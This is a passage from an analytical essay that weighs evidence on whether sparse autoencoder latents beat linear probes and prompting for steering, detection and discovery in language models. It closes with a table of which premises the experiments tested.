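Their results are more informative about the causes of the failure. When they counted only whether the concept appeared in the answer, steering with the latents did nearly as well as prompting. The latents' labels were evidently right, and most of the remaining gap must come from answers that were less fluent or ignored the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage", which is a reason to doubt the premise that a model can tolerate steering. They also found that very sparse autoencoders,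 with an L0 of about 10, steer about as well as less sparse ones. This counts against Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that a low L0 was partly to blame for poor steering.

### Known and unknown concepts

Other defenders of the method accept the negative results and say that researchers chose the wrong tasks. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, divide tasks by whether the user can name the concept in advance. The user supplies the concept in detection, steering and making a model forget something, while the method supplies it in the tasks where they see the method succeeding. For example, a researcher may want to know what makes people click on news headlines, or what a language model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A latent can reveal a familiar concept, such as surprise, that nobody had thought of testing.

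The distinction between working with known concepts and discovering unknown ones explains the results quite well. Somebody who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it and train a linear probe. The autoencoder starts at a disadvantage against that probe, because its reconstruction can't contain more information than the original activations and usually contains less. Prompting has an unfair advantage in steering, since developers train models to follow prompts. Neither probing nor prompting can be used for a concept that nobody can name yet.

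Discoveries made with an autoencoder can also be compared with baselines, however. Kantamneni and colleagues found that a latent for punctuation could distinguish human texts from ChatGPT texts in one collection with a score of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. This was a real discovery about the data, but the researchers could repeat it without an autoencoder. When they ran their logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was also most active on punctuation.

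A second case is more favourable to the latents. In a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent's classifications differed from the official labels, seemingly because some labels were wrong. A majority vote of three language models also differed from a quarter of the labels. Logistic regression led the researchers to suspect the labels too, but the single latent was correct considerably more often on the mislabelled sentences. A classifier trained on faulty labels learns some of their errors, and the latent had not been trained on those labels.

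Smith and colleagues had a similar experience at DeepMind. While inspecting latents, they noticed that one for question marks separated their harmless prompts from their harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before the main comparison, so the linear probe benefited from a correction that the autoencoder had helped them make. They think they might have found such flaws by other means, given more time.

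Neel Nanda, who leads the team, later gave a similar account in an exchange with the interpretability researcher Sam Marks. He thought most of the good applications were in discovery and generating hypotheses, and he was particularly interested in using latents to debug models. He was less sure that this should be the field's central focus. One of his co-authors compared sparse autoencoders to clustering and other general methods for finding patterns in unlabelled data. On that view, sparse autoencoders can suggest explanations of a model's behaviour, but researchers still have to show that the autoencoders do this better than methods that don't need access to the model's activations.

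Marks sees a further use, between detection and discovery, for cases where people know what is wrong with a model but have no examples that isolate the problem. For instance, a classifier that predicts professions from biographies may rely on gender, and the researcher may have no data in which gender doesn't predict profession. Marks and his colleagues removed this reliance by inspecting latents and switching off those that represented gender. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the text also works well. Marks concluded that the task had been easier than he thought, though he still believes interpretability could solve harder versions of it. A commenter doubted that such cases will arise often if people put as much effort into collecting data as they put into interpretability.

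### Does the blame lie deeper?

Marks also argued that experiments with a few latents do not test whether an autoencoder has decomposed the activations correctly. A small example supports him. Suppose harmful requests come in 50 equally common kinds, the network gives each kind its own direction at right angles to the others, and a perfect dictionary has one latent for each. A probe limited to 20 latents can recognise only 40% of harmful requests. A linear probe can use the sum of all 50 directions as its weights. It then outputs 1 for every harmful request and 0 for harmless ones, so it outperforms the 20-latent probe even though the dictionary is perfect.

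He would therefore spread the blame more widely. If a method that explains nothing beats one based on understanding, he takes this as evidence that the task needs less interpretability than people thought, whatever the tool. He counts an ordinary linear probe as a method that explains nothing, unless someone then studies its direction. Nanda replied that he would have been satisfied if the autoencoders had come close to the linear probe, but that such a large gap suggested they had not found the right concepts.

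It is also possible that the right concepts do not exist, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge. A commenter on their report made a related objection to the test. The network may have a concept of harmful intent that differs from the benchmark's definition in a few cases. A linear probe learns the benchmark's definition from the labels, while an accurate autoencoder would learn the network's concept and score lower as a result. The commenter proposed testing instead whether latents predict the model's behavior, such as refusing a request.

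Christopher Potts of Stanford University co-wrote two papers that blame different assumptions. AxBench casts doubt on learning directions without labels. In it, Wu and colleagues point out that a dictionary of directions trained on labelled examples takes fewer resources and performs better, provided the concepts can be listed beforehand. The other paper, a study of onion representations, goes further and challenges the assumption that representations are linear. AxBench offers little support for that challenge, since three linear methods performed best at detection. The weak steering scores of most single directions fit the challenge somewhat better, but Jørgensen and Hansen read their own steering results as evidence for the power of linear methods.

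Another criticism is that even success on practical tasks might have proved little. Korznikov and colleagues (2026), cited in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These scored close to fully trained autoencoders on several common evaluations. If the same holds for practical tasks, even a useful latent would be weak evidence that the autoencoder had learned the network's features, and the method's value would come mostly from providing many directions to choose from.

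### The core and the promise of usefulness

The three experiments tested some premises much more severely than others:

| Premise | Could these experiments have counted against it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A direction exists from which one can read the concept | Yes, if linear probes had failed | Supported for most of the concepts tested |
| Adding one direction changes the model's behaviour as intended | Yes, in AxBench | True of some directions, but most do it poorly |
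| The dictionary contains the concept | Partly | Usually true in AxBench, doubtful for harmful intent |
| The latent is active exactly when it should be | Yes, where texts differ from the training texts | False in at least one clear case |
| The published description fits the latent | Yes | Often false |
| A few latents generalise better than a full linear probe | Only together with the premises above | No support, and it may fail for a perfect dictionary |
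| The network has more features than dimensions | No | Untested |
| Activation vectors are sums of features | Hardly | Untested, since a probe can succeed either way |

These failures did not undermine linearity, the programme's most basic commitment, at least in the sense that concepts can be read linearly from a network's activations. Probes and difference in means rely on it as much as autoencoders do. The failures could not count against superposition either, because a linear probe works equally well on a network that has enough dimensions to represent each feature separately.

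The failures count somewhat against the commitment to sparsity. The dictionaries often had a usable latent, but its activity did not match the concept closely enough to perform as well as a direction learned from labels. Researchers can still blame the autoencoders' training data or the concepts used in the benchmarks, and the gains from chat data and better descriptions lend some support to these explanations.

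The failures most weakened the claim that understanding a network helps with practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues and the DeepMind team chose conditions where they expected latents to have an advantage, but methods that take far less compute to train outperformed the latents. For concepts that people can name and illustrate with examples, there is now little reason to expect sparse autoencoders to be the best tool. A defender can give up that expectation without changing any claim about how networks represent features, but then needs other reasons to think that the latents are the right units.
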